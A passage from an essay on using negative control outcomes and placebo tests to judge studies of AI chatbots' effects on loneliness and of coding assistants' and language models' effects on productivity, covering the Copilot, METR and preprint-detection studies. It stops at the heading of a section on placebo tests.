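Health behaviours such as vaccination work well as negative control outcomes for the selection found in influenza and statin research, which came from frailty and caution, but loneliness may have little to do with either. Suppose companion users are 0.5 SD lonelier than non-users, and each SD of loneliness raises later depressive symptoms by 0.4 SD but lowers the chance of a flu vaccination by only one percentage point. Selection alone would then produce a gap of 0.20 SD in symptoms and half a percentage point in vaccination. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the vaccination gap would be about four points, so the check would miss the bias.

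A raw difference in flu vaccination could also be a false alarm, because it would mostly reflect age. Social chatbot users were younger than non-users in all six European countries, and younger people have less reason to get the vaccine. If the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, researchers might conclude that the two groups were comparable, even though they would still differ in loneliness.

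## Experiments in which people were assigned to use or give up chatbots

Several teams have randomly assigned people to use chatbots or give them up, and their results are a benchmark for the survey estimates. But random assignment removes only selection into use. Participants still know which group they are in, report their own feelings and can drop out, so negative control outcomes are useful in trials too.

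### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Most (84.4%) said productivity was their most frequent reason for using it. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. The comparison group stopped for a day, instead of carrying on as normal, to reduce the influence of participants' expectations and to keep dropout similar in both groups. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

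Participants answered surveys before, during and two weeks after the break, along with short daily questionnaires. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations (SD). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the longer break had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
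| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Social interactions each day | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The 14-day group became less lonely and saw more people, and the gap in daily interactions widened over the fortnight. The fall in loneliness was small. At 0.10 SD, it would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and the 95% interval implied by the p-value runs from about −0.19 to −0.01. The later estimate of −0.16 has an interval of roughly −0.30 to −0.03, so the benefit lasted, but there is no good evidence that it grew. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or general wellbeing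 at either point.

They suggest that chatbots replace small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In written answers at the end of the break, 18.8% of the 14-day group described seeking more contact with people, and 7.7% mentioned turning to someone for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. But 42.3% described little or no change. An exploratory analysis also linked more socialising in the first week to lower loneliness at the end. Nobody assigned participants to socialise more, so people who felt less lonely for some other reason may have socialised more.

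Participants who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break. Random assignment makes the estimate for long-standing users trustworthy, but it can't show that years of use caused the larger benefit, because early adopters differ from later ones in other ways. The sample also probably excludes the people who rely on AI most, since everyone in it had agreed to give it up for $40 a week.

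### Talking to a chatbot every day

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a French team (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) asked randomly chosen adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those assigned to the conversations rated them as pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

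This fits the result of Zhao and colleagues, although the French participants had personal conversations and the Americans mostly gave up practical help. The French participants were instructed to discuss their experiences, feelings and concerns every day, and the control group had no equivalent task. Anyone who spends a month examining their worries may feel worse, with or without a chatbot. Assigning a third group to write about the same subjects in a diary would separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of examining worries.

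The team's analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), also includes a survey comparison. Before the experiment, the researchers measured how often participants already used AI for emotional support, company and relationship advice, and planned to relate this to loneliness. The same people would then supply both a survey estimate and a randomised one, as in the Illinois wellness study. The two estimates are less comparable here than in the Illinois study, because the survey estimate concerns habits formed over months and the randomised one concerns four weeks of following instructions.

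### Why the results on heavy use are observational

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The conditions combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every condition involved a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

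In the trial's best-known results, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, after adjustment for their starting scores. Fang and colleagues assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend on it, and their daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to 28. Comparing heavy and light users within this trial is therefore as open to distressed-user selection as a survey is.

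Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, made this criticism soon after the trial appeared. They thought it more likely that distressed people sought out the chatbot than that five minutes a day made people lonely. They also objected that Fang and colleagues had modelled loneliness at the end of the study, adjusted for loneliness at the start, instead of modelling the change in loneliness.

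The objection about minutes is sound, but switching to change scores would solve little. In the original model, each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted 0.88 points more at the end. A change score replaces 0.88 with 1, which lowers the estimate for heavy use by 0.12 points for every point lonelier heavy users were at the start. The original estimate was 0.03, so heavy users would need to have started 0.25 points lonelier for the association to vanish. Neither method accounts for people who have a bad month after the study begins and then talk to the chatbot more.

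Loneliness measured at the start of the trial can serve as a negative control outcome for this part of the study, because chatbot use during the trial cannot have changed it. If heavier users were already lonelier, that would be direct evidence of selection. The same check does not work for emotional dependence, because Fang and colleagues first measured it after participants had used the chatbot for a week.

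The number of minutes also affected the comparison between kinds of chatbot. In the paper's first version, voice users were less lonely than text users once the researchers adjusted for daily use. But voice chatbots led people to spend longer, an average of 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, against 4.4 with text. Text users who spent five minutes a day were therefore keener than most of their group, and voice users who spent the same time were less keen than most of theirs. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal minutes makes text users look lonelier even when the kind of chatbot has no effect.

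A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the whole advantage. If the 0.03 refers to one extra minute a day, the adjustment would create a false benefit of about 0.04 points for the neutral voice and 0.05 for the expressive one, compared with published benefits of 0.04 and 0.03. A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, which weakens Ophir and colleagues' preferred reading that the expressive voice had helped. It still reports worse outcomes among heavy users, but describes their extra use as voluntary, the distinction Ophir and colleagues wanted.

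*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used records from ChatGPT itself. It compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations contained more signs of emotional attachment. Because the researchers selected these people for their heavy use, the comparison can describe heavy users but can't show how heavy use affects them. The accompanying survey was also subject to selection, because it covered only the 4,076 people who chose to answer a pop-up.

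### Negative control outcomes inside a trial

In 2016, Arnold and Ercumen argued in the medical journal JAMA that randomised trials need negative control outcomes too. For example, researchers might give water filters to randomly chosen families and ask parents how often their children have diarrhoea. Parents with a filter may report less illness because they expect the filter to work or want to please the researchers. If they also report fewer bruises, which no filter prevents, receiving the filter has probably changed how they answer.

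Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, define detection bias as systematic differences in how a study determines its outcomes that arise from knowing who received which treatment. To detect it, they write, a control must share the unmeasured influences on how the outcome of interest gets recorded. In a survey, the shared-confounder condition means that the control must respond to the traits that lead people to use chatbots. Random assignment balances those traits in a trial, so there the control must respond to expectations, the wish to please and whatever makes people drop out.

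A good control for a survey may therefore be a poor one for a trial. Loneliness before the study is a useful control in research on companion chatbots, but it can't reveal biased answers in the deactivation trial, because participants reported it before they knew their group. Researchers can use it to detect uneven dropout by comparing the groups' earlier scores among only the people who finished.

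In the deactivation trial, 85.9% of the 14-day group answered the final survey, but only 74.3% of the one-day group did. Payment may explain the difference, since people earned an $80 bonus for complying with the longer break and $5.71 for the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues corrected for the uneven dropout statistically and got similar results, but the corrections assume that the recorded information accounts for who left.

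If everyone who would have stayed in the one-day group would also have stayed in the 14-day group, about 14% of the people who finished the 14-day break are extra participants, whose counterparts in the one-day group left. For these people alone to produce a gap of 0.10 SD, their loneliness would need to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than everyone else's. That is a large difference for two weeks, so dropout probably does not explain the whole result. A difference of 0.2 SD is more plausible and would account for about a quarter of the result.

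Biased answers are harder to assess because Zhao and colleagues did not name any outcome they expected to stay the same. Working time did not differ between the groups, but it can't serve as a negative control outcome because AI could easily lengthen or shorten the working day. The lack of change in emotional state is mildly reassuring, since participants who were giving overly positive answers would probably have reported better moods too. However, participants who guessed that the study was about social life might have adjusted only their answers about it.

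The follow-up survey allows one comparison of reported and recorded AI use. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the one-day group. The ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. These records are too imprecise to prove the reports wrong, and people could have cut back on other assistants. But people who had just been paid to give up AI may also have understated their use.

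The number of close friends participants had at age 15 would be a suitable negative control for this trial. The French team already plans to ask about this as background information. Two weeks without ChatGPT can't change the true number, but the question sounds related to loneliness, so a participant who wants to appear more sociable might round up. Researchers should ask it only in the final survey, because people who had answered it three weeks earlier might repeat their earlier answer.

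Zhao and colleagues could then read the answer together with loneliness before the break among those who finished:

- If the 14-day group reported more teenage friends but had started out equally lonely, inflated answers would be the likeliest cause, and the fall in loneliness would deserve less trust.
- If the 14-day group reported more teenage friends and had also started out less lonely, uneven dropout would be the likelier cause.
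- If the 14-day group reported fewer teenage friends, bias might be hiding part of the benefit.

The control could still mislead if the break really makes people less lonely, because they may then remember their youth more fondly. Asking how many friends they had should limit this better than asking how happy they were at school. Participants might also exaggerate their current social life but not their past one, and the control would not detect that.

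Sample size is the larger obstacle. With 263 and 237 people finishing, the margin of error on a negative control outcome would be about 0.18 SD, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a bias larger than the 0.10 SD effect. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 SD would take about 3,000 people in each group. The French researchers planned for about 4,000 in each group at the end of their experiment, so they could have run a useful check. Their plan includes tests for uneven dropout but no negative control outcome.

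### Loneliness, depression and the choice of comparison

Knowledge at Wharton describes a series of experiments in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that the same research compared the chatbot with watching YouTube and with sitting alone, neither of which reduced loneliness. In a study of new college students reported by 404 Media, those who exchanged messages with another student became less lonely, but those who exchanged messages with a chatbot did not.

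Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would otherwise have done. A chatbot may be better company than a video but worse than a friend. The effect may also change over time, since people could feel relieved right after a conversation but lonelier a month later if these conversations gradually replace dinners with other people.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues need not conflict with the emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues, which found no significant link between frequent AI use and later depressive symptoms, because the two differ in outcome, duration and comparison. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, and they found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing. Their participants gave up AI for two weeks, whereas Perlis and colleagues followed people for up to seven months without changing anyone's habits. The emulated trial would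 have missed any harm that AI had done to frequent users before the first survey, but a study that takes AI away from established users could reveal it.

The emulated trial was also too imprecise to exclude effects as small as these. If frequent use raised depressive symptoms by 0.05 SD, half the size of the loneliness effect, PHQ-9 scores would rise by about a third of a point, which is well inside the trial's confidence interval.

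The French experiment is harder to reconcile with the null result because it found a rise in depressive feelings. But it measured them with a single question about the previous day and assigned people to personal conversations, while Perlis and colleagues counted AI use of any kind. The French team also designed its experiment to detect effects as small as 0.06 SD, or about 0.4 points on the PHQ-9, which the emulated trial could not have ruled out.

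## GitHub Copilot at Microsoft: placebo tests of a productivity estimate

Unlike the chatbot studies described so far, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) names an outcome that the AI tool should leave unchanged. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests code as engineers type and answers their questions in a chat window. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so they were assessing their employer's product. They followed 16,223 of the company's software engineers for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check before they join the shared code) in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it.

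The researchers did not run a randomized trial because most engineers already had Copilot. Taking it away from a random group would have disrupted their work and pushed them towards other tools. They argue that such a trial would have measured the harm from losing Copilot instead of the benefit of having it. They relied instead on a within-person comparison and placebo tests. Some studies of scientists who use language models also include placebo tests.

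### Comparing engineers with themselves

Productive engineers may be more eager to use AI. A later Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), found that engineers who already created two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying a new AI tool than engineers who created none.

An invented example in which Copilot has no effect shows how much this can distort a simple comparison. One engineer completes four pull requests every week and uses Copilot heavily in 30 of 40 weeks. Another completes two every week and uses it heavily in 10 of 40. Across both engineers, heavy-use weeks average 3.5 pull requests and other weeks average 2.5, so Copilot appears to raise output by 40%, even though each engineer completes the same number in heavy-use weeks as in other weeks.

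Heilman and colleagues therefore compared each engineer's weeks with the same engineer's other weeks, using this model:

log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + Copilot level

The engineer term is a constant for each person that accounts for skill, role and anything else about them that did not change over the 43 weeks. The week term accounts for events that affected everyone, such as holidays. Coding hours are the time an engineer spent in code editors that week, and browser hours are the time spent in web browsers. The researchers included both because an engineer who works longer hours will probably use Copilot more and finish more work.

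The Copilot level for a week depends on how many suggestions, prompts and accepted suggestions the software recorded. The estimate for the heaviest-use weeks is 0.340 on the log scale, which means e^0.340 = 1.405 times as many pull requests as in a week without Copilot.

| Copilot use | Interactions in the week | Share of weeks (%) | More pull requests than in weeks without Copilot (standard error) |
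|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.5 | – |
| Low | 1–41 | 22.6 | 21.0% (1.1) |
| Moderate | 42–164 | 22.5 | 39.4% (1.3) |
| High | 165 or more | 22.4 | 40.5% (1.6) |

The headline figure describes only about the busiest fifth of weeks. If the estimates were causal, and engineers' output without Copilot would have been the same in every kind of week, the shares in the table imply that Copilot raised total output by about 23%.

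Adjusting for coding hours also changes what the estimate means, because Copilot may shorten the work. Suppose a manager assigns an engineer four tasks a week, each of which takes five hours without Copilot and four with it. The engineer submits four pull requests either way, in 20 hours or in 16. In 16 hours without Copilot, the engineer would have finished only 3.2, so a comparison at equal hours shows a 25% gain although output is the same. Heilman and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an efficiency effect. They also call it a lower bound on the total effect, provided that engineers do not spend the time they save on other things. That condition fails in the example, because the engineer spends the four saved hours on other things.

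### Colleagues' pull requests

A within-person comparison does not control for traits or circumstances that change from week to week. For example, a team with a release due on Friday may use Copilot more and also finish more work, even if Copilot doesn't help. Heilman and colleagues ran several checks for problems like this, using the same controls each time.

| Check | Result at the highest level of use |
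|---|---|
| Engineer's own pull requests (main result) | +40.5% |
| Colleagues' pull requests | +1% to +2% |
| Engineer's own pull requests, by use of Office Copilot | about +3% |
| Engineer's own pull requests, by Copilot use in the previous week | about 0 |
| Engineer's own pull requests, by Copilot use in the following week | slightly negative |
| Engineer's reviews of other people's code | higher, as for own pull requests |

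The negative control outcome is the number of pull requests that the rest of an engineer's team completed each week. One engineer's use of Copilot should do little for a colleague's output, but a team deadline would raise both. Colleagues' output rose by only 1% to 2%, so team deadlines cannot explain much of the 40.5% estimate.

Pressure that affects only part of a team is harder to exclude. If a deadline raises the output of the engineer and one of seven colleagues by 10%, the colleagues' combined output rises by about 1.4% (10% / 7), which is within the range the researchers found. Such pressure could account for a quarter of the Copilot estimate without being detected by the test. A deadline that affects only the engineer would not change the colleagues' output at all.

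Copilot use may also affect colleagues, who have to review the extra code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, reviews took longer and more code needed revision. An engineer who submits more pull requests may therefore take time away from colleagues' own work, which could hide part of the rise in their output that a shared deadline would cause. The loss to any one colleague is probably small, since several people share the reviewing.

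Even a null result on this test would not rule out personal motivation as an explanation. Some weeks an engineer sleeps well, likes the task and gets a lot done, but this does not affect colleagues' output. Colleagues' output therefore meets the shared-confounder condition for team deadlines but not for personal motivation. Heilman and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out bursts of motivation or weeks with easier tasks.

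### Office Copilot and the case of the pencil

The negative control exposure is use of Office Copilot, Microsoft's Copilot for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Teams and Outlook. If engineers simply use all AI tools more in weeks when they get a lot done, Office Copilot use should also be associated with more pull requests. The estimates stayed close to zero and reached only about 3% among the heaviest users. The researchers measured Office Copilot in days of use, so the fairest comparison is with days of GitHub Copilot use. Using GitHub Copilot on four or more days in a week was associated with 54% more pull requests.

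Office Copilot has some effect on engineers' working weeks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned access to it among 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. Those who used it in more than half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. An engineer could spend those hours coding, but the model of Heilman and colleagues holds coding hours constant, which removes most of any effect from that extra time.

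The more serious doubt is whether Office Copilot use also rises in a good week of coding, the relevant confounder. Workers in the trial by Dillon and colleagues used it most in Teams, the program for video meetings. Engineers therefore probably use it most in weeks full of meetings, and might even use it less when they are concentrating on coding. The test is good evidence against general enthusiasm for AI as the explanation, but much weaker evidence against good weeks of coding.

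This kind of check has a famous precedent in economics. Krueger (1993), *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, found that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who did not. The gap looked like a reward for computer skills, but employers may have given computers to people who would have earned more anyway. The working-paper version, Krueger (1991), tried to address this with data on home computer use. If some general trait of computer users explained their higher pay, using a computer at home should carry a similar premium to using one at work. In 1989, compared with people who used no computer, those who used one only at home earned about 7% more and those who used one only at work earned 17.7% more. Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer at work did raise pay.

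DiNardo and Pischke (1997) used a better control in *The returns to computer use revisited*. In three large German surveys, they found a computer premium similar to the American one, but also large premiums for workers who used calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils on the job. Using a pencil was not a scarce skill in the 1980s, so the pencil premium reflected the kinds of jobs, and perhaps the kinds of workers, that were already well paid. The computer premium could have had the same source.

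Home computers and pencils gave opposite impressions as controls because they indicate different traits. People who owned a home computer in 1989 were enthusiasts or had money to spare, whereas using a pencil at work indicates an office job, which is much closer to the reason employers bought someone a computer. The wage premium for Krueger's control, home computer use, was less than half the premium for using a computer at work, and could be taken as mostly reassuring. As a control, Office Copilot may be more like the home computer than the pencil.

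The pencil premium did not prove that computers had no effect on pay. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis on a 1998/99 round of the German survey. The pencil premium had disappeared, but the computer premium remained at about 15% after adjustment for the other tools. Computer users had moved towards analytical work and work with other people, which paid more, and pencil users had not. In the published article, *Returns to pencil use revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2008) put the computer premium at 8% to 15%. However, workers who sat at work still earned more than those who stood, which suggests that some selection remained. Pencils may also have become a worse marker of well-paid work by then, in which case the loss of their premium is little evidence about computers.

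The Microsoft comparison has an advantage over all of these wage studies because permanent differences between people, such as ability or type of job, cannot explain why one engineer completes more in some weeks than in others.

### Past and future use

For the timing tests, Heilman and colleagues started with a model that included Copilot use in the current week, then added use in the week before and then in the week after. Next week's use cannot cause this week's output. If the two are still related, a longer productive spell is probably raising both. Similarly, deaths before the influenza season were evidence of frailty among unvaccinated people.

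Neither measure predicted more pull requests. The estimates for the previous week were near zero, and those for the following week were slightly negative, which the researchers attribute to engineers returning to their usual level after an unusually busy week. This makes a productive month, or a long project that suits Copilot, a less likely explanation for the main result. The test would not detect a burst of work that starts and ends within one week, because it would raise Copilot use and output only in that week.

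### What a good week would look like

Heilman and colleagues also considered whether engineers were submitting more pull requests without doing more work, by spending less time reviewing colleagues' code. If so, reviews should fall as Copilot use rises. Reviews rose instead, in a pattern that the researchers describe as mirroring the one for engineers' own pull requests, and the researchers took this as evidence against a shift between the two tasks.

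That conclusion is sound, but the result also supports a less welcome interpretation that is not the paper's own. Reviews may rise with Copilot use because engineers use Copilot more in weeks when they do more of everything. If so, reviewing is a second negative control outcome, and the comparison fails that test.

A hypothetical example shows how well good weeks fit the rest of the evidence. In it, Copilot has no effect on an engineer who completes two pull requests in an ordinary week and three in a good one, with the same coding hours. Good weeks make up half of the heavy-use weeks and a tenth of the weeks without Copilot. The engineer therefore averages 2.5 pull requests in heavy-use weeks and 2.1 in weeks without Copilot, a false gain of 19%, which is nearly half the published estimate. If the good weeks are isolated and specific to the engineer, placebo tests using colleagues' output,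 Office Copilot and the neighbouring weeks will all show no effect, and reviews will rise.

For good weeks to produce the whole 40%, output per hour would need to double in them, and they would need to make up half of the heavy-use weeks but only 7% of the weeks without Copilot. Motivation alone is unlikely to do that, so it more plausibly explains part of the estimate than all of it.

Reviewing is not a clean negative control outcome either, because Copilot could increase it. Engineers may spend some of any time it saves them on reviews, which would be a benefit of Copilot, and those who submit more code may review more in return. If Copilot cannot affect reviewing, and a good week raises reviewing and writing by the same proportion, a 20% rise in reviews would leave a Copilot effect of about 17% (1.405 / 1.20 ≈ 1.17). If all the extra reviewing comes from time that Copilot saved, no correction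 is needed. The review data cannot be used to tell which case is right.

Measuring Copilot use by interactions creates a related problem. Suggestions appear as people type, so an engineer who writes new code for 20 hours will see far more of them than one who spends 20 hours tracking down a fault, and will usually submit more pull requests too. The control for coding hours does not separate the two engineers, because their hours are the same. Counting days of use instead avoids this, but Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that days of use largely reflect days spent coding.

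They tried to check whether heavy-use weeks contained easier work. Pull requests that changed seven or more files rose by 70% in the heaviest-use weeks, more than smaller ones did, so engineers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Leaving out pull requests that touched only documentation and configuration files also raised the estimate, to 58%. But the number of files measures how much code changed, not how hard the change was, and an AI tool makes it easy to change many files.

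Pull requests are also only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) linked records of more than 100,000 developers to their use of AI tools. It found that autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 180%, but that the gains shrank sharply at later stages of production. On four large app marketplaces, it found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total app use. An engineer's extra pull requests could be real and still add much less to what customers receive.

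### The command-line follow-up

Murphy-Hill, who also worked on the first paper, and two other colleagues studied Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Engineers instruct these newer agents through a text terminal. Most engineers already had the older Copilot, so the study measures what the agents added to it.

The researchers used the output of engineers who never used either agent to predict how many pull requests those who used one in the week of 5 January 2026 would have completed without it. Actual output up to 29 April was 24.0% higher than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They then repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025, three months early. This placebo date gave an estimate of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to 8.6%), so adopters' output was not already much higher than predicted in the autumn. However, the interval still includes false effects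 of up to 8.6%, more than a third of the main estimate.

The placebo date cannot detect a change that began in January. An engineer who starts a large coding project that month has a good reason to try a new coding agent in the same week, much as a bereavement could lead someone to try Replika. The comparison group is also a problem, because it includes only engineers who used neither agent until the end of April. Engineers who moved to work with little coding would tend to stay in that group while their output fell, which would make the adopters look better by comparison. Everyone had to have completed at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, but this does not prevent the problem, since an engineer could change work later.

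Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared engineers with themselves and found 50.1% more pull requests in weeks with five or more days of use than in weeks with none. They treat this as an association, not an effect, because engineers may have had lighter tasks in heavy-use weeks. The same caution applies to the 40.5% estimate from the earlier study, which has a similar design but better controls for hours. Copilot CLI was associated with a 24.9% gain and Claude Code with an 11.4% gain, although public comparisons generally favoured Claude Code for autonomous work. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that engineers gave the two agents different tasks. Such differences could just as easily affect a comparison with weeks of no use.

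### Randomised trials of coding tools

According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues' review of earlier work, field experiments that randomly gave developers AI tools have found anything from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase, so there is no single trial result to compare with the Microsoft estimate of 40.5%. These experiments measure the average effect of being offered a tool, across both heavy users and people who hardly use it. The Microsoft estimate compares weeks of heaviest use with weeks of no use, so even a perfect trial would probably find a smaller effect.

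METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has run trials closer to the efficiency measure that Heilman and colleagues used. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

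METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The table's last column converts time per task into work per hour, for rough comparison with the Microsoft estimate. For example, taking 18% less time per task means doing 1 / 0.82 = 1.22 times as much work per hour.

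| METR trial | Tools | Change in time per task (confidence interval) | Implied change in work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | Newer tools, increasingly agents such as Claude Code | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | Newer tools, increasingly agents such as Claude Code | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

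A 40.5% gain is compatible with the results for returning developers but not with those for new developers. However, METR (2026) considers the later results unreliable because of selection. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates.

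Holding back tasks before the draw keeps the comparison fair for the remaining tasks, although it makes them unrepresentative. Abandoning tasks after the draw is worse, because it undoes the randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw had ruled out AI, and one finished no such tasks. Developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so the descriptions could serve as a negative control outcome that AI could not have affected. If the finished tasks had looked harder from their descriptions in one group than in the other, uneven completion would be the likely cause.

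METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave all participants the same task instead of letting them choose. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot measures the gain from a newer model, not the gain from either model over working without AI.

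## Language models and scientists' output: a dispute over placebo tests

The Microsoft researchers had weekly software records of engineers' Copilot use. Few scientists leave such a record, so Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, inferred who used a language model from the wording of their abstracts. They reported that scientists post many more papers once they start using one. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that the method would show a rise in output even if language models had no effect on it. Their main evidence is a set of placebo treatments, which the two teams interpret differently.

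### The event study

Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The papers came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). To build a detector, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. The detector flags an abstract if its words are similar enough to those in the rewrites.

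An author's adoption month is the first month after ChatGPT's release in which they posted a flagged abstract. The team then ran an event study, which lines authors up by adoption month and tracks their output before and after it. The adoption month is month 0, and the model compares an author's output in each month with their output in month −1. The comparison group is authors who never had a flagged abstract, whose output shows the changes that were happening regardless of adoption.

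The analysis covered 168,553 authors between January 2022 and mid-2024 and left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing fast for other reasons. After authors adopted language models, their monthly output rose relative to that of non-adopters by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The rise was largest, at 89.3%, for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that language models help most with writing in a second language.

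Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim to have found a causal effect, and warned that the adoption date might itself depend on productivity. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study with the same weakness, which also inferred adoption from text and linked it to 15% higher output in 2023 and 36% in 2024.

### How a useless detector finds an effect

Suppose the detector flags each paper at random with probability p. An author who posts n papers in a month has at least one flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.147, this probability is 14.7% for one paper and 38% for three, so the adoption month tends to be one in which the author posted more papers than usual.

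The month before adoption has the opposite problem. By definition it contains no flagged paper, and months without one tend to have few papers. Later months may or may not contain a flagged paper, so the event study compares ordinary months with one that has unusually low output.

Renault and colleagues calculated the size of the resulting error, assuming that language models have no effect and that an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, as it would if papers appeared independently at a steady average rate.

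1. Flagged papers then arrive at an average rate of μp a month and unflagged papers at μ(1 − p), and the two counts are independent of each other.
2. The month before adoption has no flagged papers, so its expected output is just the unflagged part, μ(1 − p).
3. Any month after adoption can contain both kinds, so its expected output is μ.
4. The ratio of after to before is μ / μ(1 − p) = 1 / (1 − p). The event study reports the logarithm of this ratio, which is −log(1 − p).

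With p = 0.147, the false effect is −log(0.853) = 0.159, an apparent rise of 17%. An author who averages one paper a month would post 0.85 papers in the month before the first flag, 1.93 in the month of the flag and 1.00 in each month afterwards. An author's average output μ cancels out, so the false effect after adoption is the same for prolific and occasional authors.

The comparison group does not remove the error. It consists of authors who never had a flagged paper, so their output is low by the same factor in every month the detector covers. The output of adopters and non-adopters would therefore move in parallel before adoption, which researchers usually take as a sign that the comparison is fair.

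A better detector would not help either. Even if it identified every assisted paper correctly, so that p was the true share of assisted papers, there would still be no assisted papers in the month before the first one.

The published chart of the event study left out month 0. When Renault and colleagues reran the original code and included month 0, output spiked in that month, as the argument predicts. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100,000 authors whose average output was steady and unaffected by language models. Dating adoption by the first flag produced a statistically significant rise in 99.8% of tests, compared with 4.9% when they assigned the dates at random.

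### The placebo tests

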